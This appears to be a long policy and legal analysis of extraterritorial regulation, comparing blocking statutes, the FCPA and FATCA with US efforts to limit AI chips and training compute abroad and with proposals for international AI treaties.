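On November 30, 2026, the US State Department, Department of Homeland Security and Trade Representative issued a joint advisory on six Chinese decrees. They concluded that "all U.S. companies with business-related interests in China should be concerned" (Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). Besides Decrees 834 and 835, the advisory covers decrees on capital and technology transfers, critical minerals, border controls, and chip designs. In a national emergency, the chip design decree lets the Chinese government license a protected foreign design without its owner's consent.

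U.S. agencies warned that companies might have to choose which country's law to follow (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks*, 2026). They advised companies to study the six Chinese decrees, map their dependence on Chinese suppliers and consult lawyers. China's commerce ministry rejected the assessment the next day (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms*, 2026).

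The advisory is evidence that the US government takes the decrees seriously, though the government also has an interest in encouraging companies to leave China. The advice leaves companies to bear the consequences of the conflict. Exempting companies from American rules that China has formally ordered them to disobey would help them more, but it would also let China create exemptions simply by issuing orders.

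### What blocking achieves

Blocking statutes have done little to stop large companies from obeying American rules. European companies doing business with Iran cared more about access to American finance than about the EU's ban. The Hikvision award is too small to change a major shipping line's behavior, and nobody has shown that carriers now accept cargo they once would have refused.

Lawsuits in China can make complying with foreign restrictions more expensive, especially for companies with assets there. In early 2026 the state-controlled company Haiyue sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million after they held up its payments for oil and later cited American sanctions. In May the Chinese technology company Wingtech sued its Dutch subsidiary Nexperia and senior executives for about $1.2 billion over the Dutch government's restrictions. Morrison Foerster describes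 both disputes as pending, so the courts may not award these amounts.

Some of that burden may fall on the Chinese companies that the law is meant to protect. The cloud operator in Singapore could ask its next Chinese customer for a large deposit, charge a higher price or refuse the contract. A court can order compensation for a broken contract more easily than it can make foreign companies offer new ones. Decree 834 may let China punish some refusals, but frequent use would give foreign companies another reason to limit their business in China.

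There is better evidence that these laws give states bargaining power. The EU combined Regulation 2271/96 with a case at the World Trade Organization, and from 1996 American presidents repeatedly suspended the part of the Helms-Burton Act that allowed lawsuits over confiscated Cuban property. After visiting China in May 2026, President Trump indicated that he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries. But the two countries were also negotiating other parts of their relationship, so MOFCOM's order may have had little to do with it.

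This kind of leverage lasts only as long as the other government values the bargain. Trump allowed the Helms-Burton lawsuits to begin in May 2019, although the EU's blocking statute was still in force. China has more to offer or withhold than the EU, including rare earths, and can tie a blocking order to negotiations over them. A Chinese order against the remote-access rule would therefore be more likely to win a license or a delay from Washington than to persuade a Singaporean operator to break the rule.

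## US foreign-bribery and tax-reporting laws that became shared standards

Other governments have sometimes adopted their own versions of American laws that apply abroad. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) makes foreign banks report their American customers to the US tax authority. Each law led to an international standard, the FCPA after twenty years and FATCA after four, and dozens of countries now apply these standards.

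### A bribery law that bound mainly American companies

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) came out of the Watergate scandal. Investigators of illegal campaign contributions found that American companies also kept secret funds for bribing foreign officials. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, offered an amnesty to companies that disclosed such payments, and more than 400 did. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid out over $100 million, some of it to Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) shows that the law's leading supporters in the Senate saw the bribery mainly as a Cold War problem, because revelations of it brought down friendly governments and made capitalism look corrupt.

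The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act covered American citizens and companies, which the United States could regulate because of their nationality. It also covered foreign companies with securities registered in the United States, which had chosen to raise money there. Other foreign companies could go on paying bribes, and Germany and Britain let their companies deduct bribes from taxable income.

American companies complained that they were losing contracts. In a 1981 survey by Congress's auditors, more than 30 percent of the companies with foreign business said the ban had cost American firms sales. These companies disliked the law and were giving their opinion, and reliable figures never became available. The Senate Banking Committee's *The International Anti-Bribery Act of 1998* (1998) cites allegations that foreign firms had used bribery in about 180 contracts worth nearly $80 billion since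 mid-1994, but states that nobody could calculate the losses with certainty.

Successive administrations kept the law but hardly enforced it. Brewster counts only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. She thinks this restraint helped the law survive by keeping costs to American business low. The political scientist Ellen Gutterman gives more weight to morality, arguing that no politician could openly vote to allow bribery. Both explanations may be right, since a law that is embarrassing to repeal and expensive to enforce is likely to stay on the books but rarely be used.

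### From the instruction of 1988 to the convention of 1997

The United States had sought an international agreement on foreign bribery from the start. Talks at the United Nations failed because of Cold War politics and a dispute over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In world trade talks, other governments said that corruption was not a trade issue.

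When Congress amended the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1988, it told the president to try again to negotiate an international agreement, preferably through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy economies. The choice made sense because its members included the home countries of American exporters' main competitors.

Agreement still took nine years, and American pressure was only part of the reason governments reached it. Economists at the World Bank and elsewhere produced evidence that corruption held back poor countries, which made it harder to defend bribery as harmless. Bribery scandals in Germany, France and Britain made their governments reluctant to appear lenient on corruption. General Electric, which had decided that doing business without bribes suited it, lobbied for a treaty through the International Chamber of Commerce, as did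 the campaign group Transparency International.

Thirty-three countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997. Each must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official, interpret its territorial jurisdiction broadly, and prosecute its own nationals for bribes paid abroad if its legal system allows this. When more than one country has jurisdiction over the same bribe, any of them can ask the others to consult on who should prosecute.

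In 1998, Congress extended the FCPA to cover bribery by American companies and citizens that took place entirely outside the United States, and any foreigner who did something to further a bribe while on American territory. If a Brazilian executive met a middleman in Miami to arrange a payment to a Nigerian minister, US prosecutors could charge the executive even if the executive's company had no American securities. The Senate Banking Committee wanted courts to read this territorial link broadly, without requiring "an extensive physical connection" to the bribe.

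Enforcement grew greatly. Brewster counts 428 cases between 1997 and 2016, and the ten largest fines averaged $484 million. Seven of these fell on foreign companies, including the largest, $800 million for Siemens of Germany. In her account, the convention made this possible by letting prosecutors pursue both American companies and their foreign rivals. Foreign governments had accepted the principle, so they stopped protecting their companies and began helping with evidence.

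The timing fits Brewster's explanation, but Congress also gave prosecutors stronger tools against corporate fraud in 2002, and more foreign companies listed their shares in the United States. She acknowledges both changes, and they make it difficult to say how much of the increase the convention caused.

### Whether American cases led other countries to enforce

By the end of 2008, only ten signatories to the convention besides the United States had completed even one enforcement case. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) tested whether an American prosecution of a country's firms led that country to start enforcing its own foreign-bribery law.

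One study covered the original OECD signatories of the Anti-Bribery Convention between 1998 and 2008. It recorded when the United States brought Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) cases against each country's firms and when each country brought its own first foreign-bribery case. Allowing for other differences between countries, it estimated that the odds of a first national case were about twenty times higher after an American case.

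A twentyfold increase in the odds of a first case raises its probability by a smaller factor. If a country had a 5 percent chance of bringing its first case in a given year, the odds were 1 to 19. Multiplying them by twenty gives 20 to 19, or a chance of about 51 percent, which makes a case about ten times as likely.

Kaczmarek and Newman suggest that an American case against a foreign firm serves as a warning to other firms in that country, helps its prosecutors get money and support, and embarrasses its government. Germany and Britain began enforcing their foreign-bribery laws after American authorities had opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace. Farrell (2012), in *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law*, concludes that many governments were reluctant to prosecute their own firms until the United States did.

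Another possible explanation is that Germany and Britain export a great deal, including to corrupt countries, so their companies had more opportunities to pay bribes and attract prosecutors' attention in both Europe and the United States. A first case is also weak evidence of lasting enforcement. Germany has completed cases almost every year since its first, while all of Hungary's came from one investigation.

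Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, a working paper, examined both problems using official OECD data on 29 countries up to 2018.

| Test | Estimated effect of an American case |
|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman's original result for first cases | About 21 times |
| A similar test with newer and better data | 4.5 times |
| A test that also counts later cases | 2.9 times for the first case, and no significant effect on later ones |
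| The same test, allowing for exports to corrupt countries | No significant effect on first or later cases |

The last result does not prove that American cases had no effect, because the sample contains only 18 first cases and the margin of error in the final test runs from roughly halving a country's rate of first enforcement to more than quadrupling it. American prosecutions may well have prompted some governments to act for the first time. There is little evidence that they led to regular enforcement, and eight of the original signatories had still not completed a case when Acorn and Allen wrote.

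### The Hoskins case and the pause of 2025

American courts have limited how far prosecutors can extend the FCPA. Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive, worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom. Prosecutors accused him of helping to arrange bribes in Indonesia to win a power-plant contract for Alstom's American subsidiary. He did not travel to the United States during the scheme.

In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York held, partly because of the presumption against extraterritoriality, that prosecutors could not use conspiracy law to reach a foreigner whom Congress had left out of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. They could still convict Hoskins under the act if he had acted as an agent of the American subsidiary. A jury found that he had, but the trial judge overturned the convictions under the act for lack of evidence, and the appeals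 court agreed in 2022. His convictions for money laundering stood.

Under the decision, the act does not cover foreigners who do nothing on American soil and do not work for or represent a company the act covers. The convention partly fills this gap by requiring Britain to have its own law against what Hoskins allegedly did, though whether anyone is punished under that law depends on British prosecutors.

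On February 10, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to stop opening Foreign Corrupt Practices Act investigations for 180 days, with limited exceptions, and to review existing ones. He argued that excessive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. American companies had made a similar complaint in 1981.

In new guidelines issued on June 9, the department gave priority to bribery that involved drug cartels, threatened national security or took business from identifiable American companies, and told prosecutors not to pursue routine business practices. It had already dropped its case against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company. But enforcement continued, and in November 2025 the Guatemalan telecommunications company Comcel agreed to pay about $118 million over bribes to legislators.

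Other countries' laws stayed in force throughout. Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025. Law360's *Foreign Countries Have Strong Foundation To Fill FCPA Void* (2025), a law firm's commentary, argues that other countries could take over much of the work, since agencies from 62 countries had helped with successful American cases in the previous decade. This may be optimistic, because helping American prosecutors is much easier than starting a case against an important exporter at home, which many members have never done.

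The new guidelines may also make it harder for prosecutors to get help from other governments. According to Brewster, those governments accepted American cases against their companies partly because American companies faced the same treatment. They have less reason to cooperate if prosecutors choose cases based on whether an American competitor lost money.

### How FATCA made foreign banks report

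The United States taxes its citizens and residents on their worldwide income, but it had trouble finding accounts they kept in foreign banks. After a scandal over hidden accounts at the Swiss bank UBS, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010. From July 2014, foreign banks had to look for American customers and report their names, balances and income to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

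A bank that does not report loses 30 percent of its income from American sources. If a Swiss bank earned $200 million a year in dividends and interest on American securities, the American institution paying that income would withhold $60 million and send it to the IRS. No Swiss court has to approve, and the IRS does not have to find any Swiss assets. European regulators trying to collect fines from Clearview had no comparable payment to intercept.

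But many countries had privacy or bank-secrecy laws that barred banks from giving customer data to a foreign government, so a bank there had to either break the law at home or lose 30 percent of its American income.

The United States resolved most of these conflicts through agreements with other governments. Under the most common type, Model 1, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. The IRS gets the same information, but the bank is obeying its own government. Under Model 2, the bank reports directly to the IRS with its government's agreement. Banks covered by either model avoid the 30 percent deduction as long as they comply.

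*Hidden Treasures*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Beer, Coelho and Leduc 2019), counts 113 jurisdictions that had reached such agreements, although 25 of the agreements were not yet in force. Some partners also receive data about their own residents' accounts in the United States, but they receive less than they provide, because the United States does not tell them account balances or make its banks identify the people behind shell companies.

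### The Common Reporting Standard

Other governments soon wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. Banks were already building systems to search for American customers, and a single standard would cost them less than separate rules for each country. In 2013 the G20, a group of major economies, endorsed automatic exchange of tax information, and in July 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which draws largely on FATCA.

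Besides FATCA, there was also a European model. EU countries had been exchanging information about interest payments since 2005, but people could avoid this system by holding accounts through trusts or companies.

Under the CRS, each country collects data from its banks on their foreign customers and sends it every year to the countries where those customers live. Members generally have to provide the same kind of data they receive. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025. The United States has not joined. It already gets data on its taxpayers through FATCA, so joining would mainly require it to give other countries more data.

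### What happened to money held offshore

Automatic reporting appears to have reduced foreign-owned deposits in tax havens by about 25 percent, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 37 percent. Beer and colleagues estimated this by comparing changes in deposits in havens with changes elsewhere, using data from 39 countries between 1995 and 2018. Older agreements, under which a tax authority had to request information about a particular person, had no statistically significant effect. This is plausible because a tax authority rarely knows whom to ask about when accounts are secret.

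The effect of each system is harder to isolate. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimate that the CRS alone reduced deposits in tax havens by 11.5 percent, or about $45 billion, in the short term. Beer and colleagues' estimate for FATCA alone is large but not statistically significant.

Studies of FATCA alone find clearer signs of an effect. Lisa De Simone and two colleagues found that investment in American securities from tax havens fell by 21 percent, or $15.3 billion, between 2012 and 2015, according to Stanford's business school. Some of that money probably belonged to Americans who had been investing at home through secret foreign accounts. D'avino also finds, in *Counteracting offshore tax evasion*, that FATCA reduced deposits at American banks' branches in tax havens.

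Deposits can fall without people paying more tax. Some of FATCA's targets seem to have bought houses or art instead, which banks do not report. Danish tax records provide more direct evidence. According to Parrinello, the CRS may have closed about 70 percent of Denmark's offshore tax gap, even though total wealth held offshore did not fall. The Danish tax authority could now see much of that wealth.

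Denmark may not be typical. Havens still report about 40 percent less wealth than they are estimated to hold. Parrinello also describes research that found no response to the CRS where havens enforced it weakly.

The United States has become attractive to people who want secrecy. Casi and colleagues found that foreign deposits there rose by about $55 billion after the CRS began. Beer and colleagues found that deposits from offshore centers into the United States rose by more than 20 percent after those centers signed FATCA agreements, although the statistical evidence is weak. Neither result proves that tax evaders moved the money, but both would be expected if the largest financial center stayed outside the CRS. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a law journal comment, argues that the United States should join the CRS and support it with a withholding penalty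 like FATCA's.

### Conditions that helped the two laws spread

Both laws depended on US control of something foreign companies needed. The bribery law used access to American investors, and the tax-reporting law used income from American securities. This gave companies a reason to comply before their own governments had agreed to anything.

Both laws also had supporters who gained from wider coverage. American exporters wanted their rivals to face the same ban on bribery. The resemblance is weaker for FATCA, because the pressure for a wider standard came mainly from foreign governments that wanted tax revenue and from a financial industry that preferred one set of procedures.

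Other states could adopt the bribery and tax-reporting rules without giving up an important policy. A German law against bribing foreign officials makes as much sense as an American one, and France can use data on its taxpayers' foreign accounts just as the United States can. Governments still had to want the rules, and for bribery that took two decades of research, scandals and lobbying.

Finally, the United States offered a way to resolve conflicts between its laws and those of other countries. This mattered most for FATCA, because agreements between governments removed the conflict with privacy law. The bribery convention had fewer conflicts to resolve, since no country required its companies to pay bribes, but it gave prosecutors a procedure for sharing evidence and consulting on overlapping cases.

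Two successful laws are not enough to show that these conditions are necessary, especially since both were chosen because they succeeded. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which covers property that Cuba confiscated from Americans, is a useful comparison because it never became a shared standard.

The Helms-Burton Act also gave the United States leverage over foreign companies, but less of it. Foreign companies risked lawsuits in American courts, and their executives could lose their US visas, but a company with little American business could ignore both. The act's main supporters were former property owners and opponents of Cuba's government, while many American exporters would have preferred to trade with Cuba. Most importantly, the act supported an embargo that Europe and Canada rejected, so they had no reason to copy it and passed blocking laws instead.

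One part of Helms-Burton came closer to becoming a shared rule. In May 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to discourage investment in illegally confiscated property anywhere in the world. The EU would deny public loans and insurance to such investments, and the Clinton administration would ask Congress for power to waive the visa ban. Congress never granted that power, and the agreement did not take effect. European governments could accept a general rule about confiscated property even though they rejected a campaign against Cuba. The failure suggests that a standard other governments can accept is not enough if the state that started the dispute cannot keep its own commitments.

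### Whether AI chips and models meet the conditions

| Condition | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A chokepoint | Strong while chipmakers need American technology | Strong for hosted models, but very weak once a developer publishes the weights |
| Supporters who want others covered | American chip and equipment makers | European developers that compete with foreign ones |
| A rule others could adopt | Allies could adopt the current controls, but China could not | Many states could adopt duties to test and disclose |
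| An offer that ends legal conflict | Only exemptions and informal cooperation so far | Less needed, because most rules do not yet conflict |

The chip controls give the United States more leverage than any of these other regimes, because a leading chip factory would find it harder to replace American equipment than a bank would to do without American securities. Extending the controls to other countries also has the kind of supporters the bribery convention had, American companies whose foreign competitors face looser rules. In early 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, complained that competitors in Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere could still make sales and provide services in China that its members could not.

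The main difficulty in making the chip controls a shared standard is that they are aimed at China, which cannot adopt a rule meant to keep advanced chips from its own companies. In this respect the controls resemble the embargo on Cuba more than the ban on bribery. A group of allies could still share them, as the Netherlands and Japan already do in part. Every state could more easily accept a rule that data centers must identify anyone who rents a very large amount of computing power, because China might also want to know who is training powerful models on its territory.

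Such a rule could follow the method of the FATCA agreements. A Malaysian data center could report its largest customers to Malaysia's government, which would pass the information to BIS. Malaysian law would then require the report, just as the law of a bank's own country requires reporting under Model 1. But FATCA only requires information, which does little harm to an honest taxpayer, while Section 744.24 can stop a customer from renting the chips at all. An agreement with Malaysia would not prevent a company in Hangzhou from suing over a canceled contract, so the United States would need China's agreement too.

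Rules for AI models vary much more. Like the bribery law, the EU AI Act binds both local companies and their foreign rivals, and South Korea has already adopted some of the same duties. However, the harm from advanced models is harder to document than the harm from corruption was by the 1990s, so governments that expect to gain from lighter rules are harder to persuade.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's foreign users could not become a useful common standard. If every country kept foreigners away from its best models, each could use only its own. A narrower rule against supplying dangerous capabilities to hackers or weapons programs would have a better chance of becoming a common standard, since most governments fear those users.

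How the initiating state behaves also affects whether others join. The United States could stay outside the CRS because foreign banks needed access to its markets and would report to it anyway. It may be able to do the same with chips for some time. But unequal terms, such as the exemption for American-owned data centers in Malaysia, make a rule look less like a common safety measure and more like protection for American companies.

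## How far one state's reach can replace a treaty

A treaty binds the states that join it, but a state acting alone needs its own link to each foreign company and a way to make the company comply. The table compares how states have tried to do this.

| Measure | Link claimed | Who must obey | Means of enforcement | Foreign response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pipeline controls, 1982 | American parent companies and technology | European companies | Loss of American goods | Protests and orders to deliver | Withdrawn within five months |
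| US controls on chips made abroad | American technology and security | Foreign makers and sellers | Loss of American supplies, fines | Little protest from allies, protest from China | Major chipmakers comply |
| US rule on chip rentals, 2026 | American technology in the chips, and security | Foreign data centers and their suppliers | Loss of chips, Entity List | Cooperation from Malaysia and Singapore, threats from China | Too early to judge |
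| US order on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Territory and nationality | An American company | Penalties at home | Requests for access | Foreign users cut off, order withdrawn after 18 days |
| EU AI Act | Sale in the EU, or use of output there | Foreign developers and some users | Fines, exclusion from the market | Some companies adapt worldwide | Strong over sellers, weak over others |
| European privacy orders to Clearview and DeepSeek | Monitoring people in Europe, or serving them | American and Chinese companies | Fines, pressure on app stores | No help from American courts in collecting fines | No EU fine on Clearview paid |
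| China's rare-earth rules, 2025 | Chinese materials and technology | Foreign manufacturers | Loss of Chinese supplies | Tariff threat, objections | Suspended before they applied to foreign-made goods |
| EU and Chinese blocking laws | Harm to their own companies and interests | Mostly companies at home | Lawsuits, fines | Some American waivers | Large companies mostly still obey Washington |
| US bribery and tax-reporting laws | Nationality, access to American finance | Companies and banks | Prosecution, a 30 percent deduction | Similar laws elsewhere | Shared standards |

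All of these measures depend on something the regulating state controls at home, such as goods, customers, payments or a company's assets. Whether a foreign company complies depends more on how much it needs that thing than on how strong the state's legal claim is. European regulators had a good claim over Clearview but collected nothing. The American claim over chips made in Taiwan is disputed, but chipmakers follow the rule because they need American equipment.

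The measures differ most in how other governments responded. European governments ordered their companies to defy the pipeline controls, but Malaysia told its data centers to comply with the rental rule. Only the bribery and tax-reporting rules became shared standards, because other governments came to want the same rules for themselves.

### Four developers and one limit on training

Suppose the United States wants to stop anyone in the world from training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold used in both the AI Diffusion Rule and China's draft export controls. The table shows which existing rule comes closest to imposing this limit on each of four hypothetical developers.

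| Developer | Closest existing rule | How the developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A São Paulo company with its own Nvidia chips | US chip controls | Use chips it already has |
| A Hangzhou company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia | US rule on chip rentals | Rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators |
| A Beijing company that uses Chinese chips and sells a chatbot in Germany | EU AI Act | Keep its most capable model out of Europe |
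| A Shanghai laboratory that uses Chinese chips and has only Chinese customers | None that a foreign state can easily enforce | No need to avoid anything |

The São Paulo company now needs an American license to buy more advanced chips, and BIS could make the training limit a condition of that license. The legal basis would be fairly strong, since the company would have accepted the limit in exchange for the chips, but it would be weaker for chips the company bought in 2025 without that condition. BIS could call a very large training run a new use that needs a license, but fining the company for it would amount to commanding a Brazilian company in Brazil. BIS would gain leverage as those chips wore out and the company needed new ones.

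The Hangzhou company can rent up to 757 of Nvidia's H100 chips from a Malaysian operator without the operator needing a license, if the operator has no other Chinese customers. If each chip runs at half its maximum 8-bit speed, together they perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second:

757 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.5 × 10^17

At that rate, 10^26 operations would take more than four years, so the rental rule would make it impractical to exceed the limit with one operator. But the same chips could reach a limit of 10^24 operations in about 15 days.

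The United States could also order American cloud companies to enforce the limit. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48 percent of the capacity elsewhere, in line with their share of investment, American territory and nationality together would cover about three-quarters of the total:

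54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

This estimate is probably too high, because Richardson and colleagues had little public information on data centers in China. It still suggests that most large training runs on rented chips would need a company the United States can regulate.

The EU AI Act requires the Beijing company to assess the risks of a highly capable model that it sells in Germany, but it does not limit training. The EU could refuse to admit any model trained beyond a set limit, but the company could then sell a smaller model in Germany and use its largest one at home. To prevent this, the EU would have to exclude every developer that trained such a model anywhere, even if the product it sold in Europe was harmless. The EU would still be refusing access to its market, but the company might get China's government to challenge the exclusion at the World Trade Organization.

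The Shanghai laboratory needs no foreign chips, cloud services or customers. BIS might argue that the laboratory's chips were made with American technology, as it did with Huawei's, but it could not easily enforce that claim. Other countries would have the same problem with a Californian laboratory that trained a model only for its own use.

### Jurisdiction over a harm that has not happened

If the Shanghai laboratory's model might cause a catastrophe in the United States, Washington could try to claim jurisdiction on that basis. The effects principle fits this claim poorly, because a training run in Shanghai has no substantial effect in the United States while it is only a computation.

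Courts have sometimes accepted jurisdiction before any harm occurred. In *Liangsiriprasert v. United States* (1990), the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court, held that Hong Kong could try people who conspired in Thailand to traffic drugs in Hong Kong, even if they had not yet done anything in the territory. But those conspirators would have intended a crime in Hong Kong, whereas a laboratory that builds a model for Chinese banks and hospitals does not intend one in the United States, even if it takes a reckless risk.

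Washington might argue that the risk itself is an effect. If a training run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million Americans, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives, which is substantial. But nobody can measure such a probability reliably, and the law of jurisdiction has no agreed method for choosing between estimates, so each government could choose one that justified the rule it wanted.

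International law recognizes risks of this kind in other areas. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm across a border. The articles are not a binding treaty and concern harm with physical causes, such as a chemical leak, so it is unclear whether they apply to AI. They place the duties on the state where the activity occurs, which should assess the risk and notify and consult the states that might be harmed. They would therefore support an American demand that China supervise the laboratory, but not an American order to the laboratory itself.

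The protective principle is more promising because it does not require harm to have occurred. For example, a state may prosecute a foreigner for counterfeiting its currency before anyone spends the notes. The laboratory's work would fall outside the Restatement's narrow wording, but it could fall within Voetelink's broader reading. Ryngaert's demand for a verifiable threat or a proportionate measure would then be important. A training limit based on published tests of dangerous capabilities would meet that demand better than one based on a general fear of losing control of AI.

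China could also invoke a broad protective principle. The most capable public models come from American companies, so China could claim jurisdiction over laboratories in California on the same grounds.

Even a valid claim of jurisdiction would leave Washington few ways to enforce it. American authorities could arrest the laboratory's managers if they traveled to the United States or to a country willing to extradite them. They could refuse the managers visas, cut the laboratory off from American banks, or pressure China's government through trade. They could probably find the data center by satellite if it was large enough, but they could not inspect it. Sabotage and military strikes might stop the training, but no ground of jurisdiction authorizes them.

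### What one state can achieve alone

A state can act faster on its own than through a treaty. The US government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with its order. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If officials learned that a dangerous training run would begin next month, they could not rely on a treaty that had yet to be negotiated.

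The penalties can also be large, as they were for Seagate and Siemens. Many treaties leave punishment to each member state, which may not want to punish its own most valuable companies.

Major powers may never agree to a treaty on AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If the same is true of AI, the realistic alternative to unilateral rules may be no limits at all.

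Dodge argued in 1998 that laws with foreign reach encourage international negotiation in the long run, because other governments want a say in rules that affect their companies. The bribery and tax-reporting laws support this view more clearly than the chip controls do. The chip controls have led Washington and Beijing to bargain over suspending controls, but not to agree on a shared limit on dangerous AI.

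Ryngaert's 2020 book *Selfless Intervention* defends extraterritorial jurisdiction on moral grounds, arguing that a state may use it to protect interests that all states share, as well as its own. A limit on models that could kill people everywhere would seem to qualify, but it would be hard to call the limit selfless if American companies could exceed it and keep the profits. Criddle is skeptical of such defenses because states usually extend their laws abroad after failing to win international support, and often at other countries' expense.

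### Why a limit set by one state may fail

The American limit on foreign developers would not bind American ones. More than half of the world's computing capacity would remain outside it, including most of what the leading American laboratories use. Other governments would have good reason to suspect that it was meant to preserve an American lead.

Congress could remove that objection by limiting American developers too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The bill, which has not become law, would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

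A domestic ban would make American demands more credible, but it might not be enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, argues that if only the leading country stopped, the second-place country would catch up and continue.

A state can also give up its own rules in negotiations. The United States and China have twice postponed their strictest export controls during trade talks. The American licenses for selling certain chips to China come with a 25 percent tariff on chips made abroad, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). The government therefore now earns money from sales it had treated as too dangerous to allow. Congress could make such exchanges harder. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of more advanced chips to China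 for two years and require congressional approval for individual licenses.

Treaties can also end. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), START had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor treaty, before it expired. Treaties still have an advantage because members usually have to give each other notice and an explanation before leaving, whereas BIS can suspend a rule without consulting the governments that rely on it.

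Controls also encourage other countries to develop substitutes. If Chinese companies replace Nvidia's chips with good domestic ones, the Hangzhou company becomes as hard to reach as the Shanghai laboratory. MIRI thinks this will take a long time because the supply chain for advanced chips is complex. Substitutes for American models are closer, though a large gap remains. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, completed a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

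### The consent of those who must obey

Criddle would object to unilateral rules even if they worked, because peoples have a right to self-determination, which the two main UN human rights covenants recognize. In the colonial period, European states generally accepted that they could not make law for people in one another's territory, but they did not apply this limit to peoples they considered uncivilized. Criddle sees a modern form of that practice when a powerful state imposes its rules on foreigners who cannot vote in that state.

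On this view, applying the American limit on computation in São Paulo would be wrongful even if the United States had a genuine connection to the chips, because Brazilians would have had no part in setting the limit. The objection would disappear if Brazil had accepted the same limit in a treaty.

A good reply to the self-determination objection is that Americans have not consented to a foreign training run that might kill them, and the country where it takes place may not let them vote either. Criddle answers that states have other effective ways to counter threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks. That answer is less convincing for the Shanghai laboratory, because diplomatic pressure may fail and nobody would want to wait for an attack. But the objection remains strong where the danger is uncertain and the foreign government is willing to negotiate.

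The AI Diffusion Rule let governments in its middle tier, which included most developing countries, double their countries' limits on chip imports by agreeing to align their export controls with American standards. The legal writer Shivam Kumar objects in Völkerrechtsblog that these governments had no right to an explanation, no international body to hear an appeal and no real part in setting the criteria. Kumar argues that this undermines the equality of states under the UN Charter and the right to development that the UN General Assembly declared in 1986.

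The tiers are gone, but the complaint also applies to the new license requirement for Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries. It is a weak legal argument against a U.S. refusal to sell chips, especially since the 1986 declaration is not binding. It is more persuasive when the U.S. government tells a Malaysian company what it may do with chips it already owns.

Kumar admits that fairer criteria would still sort countries into groups, and that the most technologically advanced states would have the most influence over the criteria. Kumar's modest proposal is to include affected countries in the discussion. During the Cold War, the Western allies set export controls without the countries they targeted. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced that system in 1996. It has more members, publishes its control lists and reviews them regularly. But its decisions require consensus, and Russia has effectively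 blocked new controls on advanced chips since invading Ukraine.

### Trade rules for countries that stay outside

A treaty can apply some of the same pressure as unilateral rules while giving its members a say in the rules. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did this through trade bans. Starting in 1990, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and an amendment required them to ban exports to non-members starting in 1993. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it followed the protocol's limits. Every UN member state eventually joined the protocol.

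The treaty succeeded partly because of its trade bans, but also because industry developed substitutes and richer members paid many of the poorer members' costs. Members considered extending the bans to goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The American rule on foreign-made chips also depends on how a product was made, though there are far fewer advanced chip factories to check.

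Several proposals for AI would follow this approach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would turn the existing chip export controls into a non-proliferation system modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The most detailed recent draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would begin with the United States and China.

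The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. That limit is one hundredth of the one in the example above and lower than the total DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. Members would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The American rental rule applies only from 758 H100s, about 47 times the draft's threshold.

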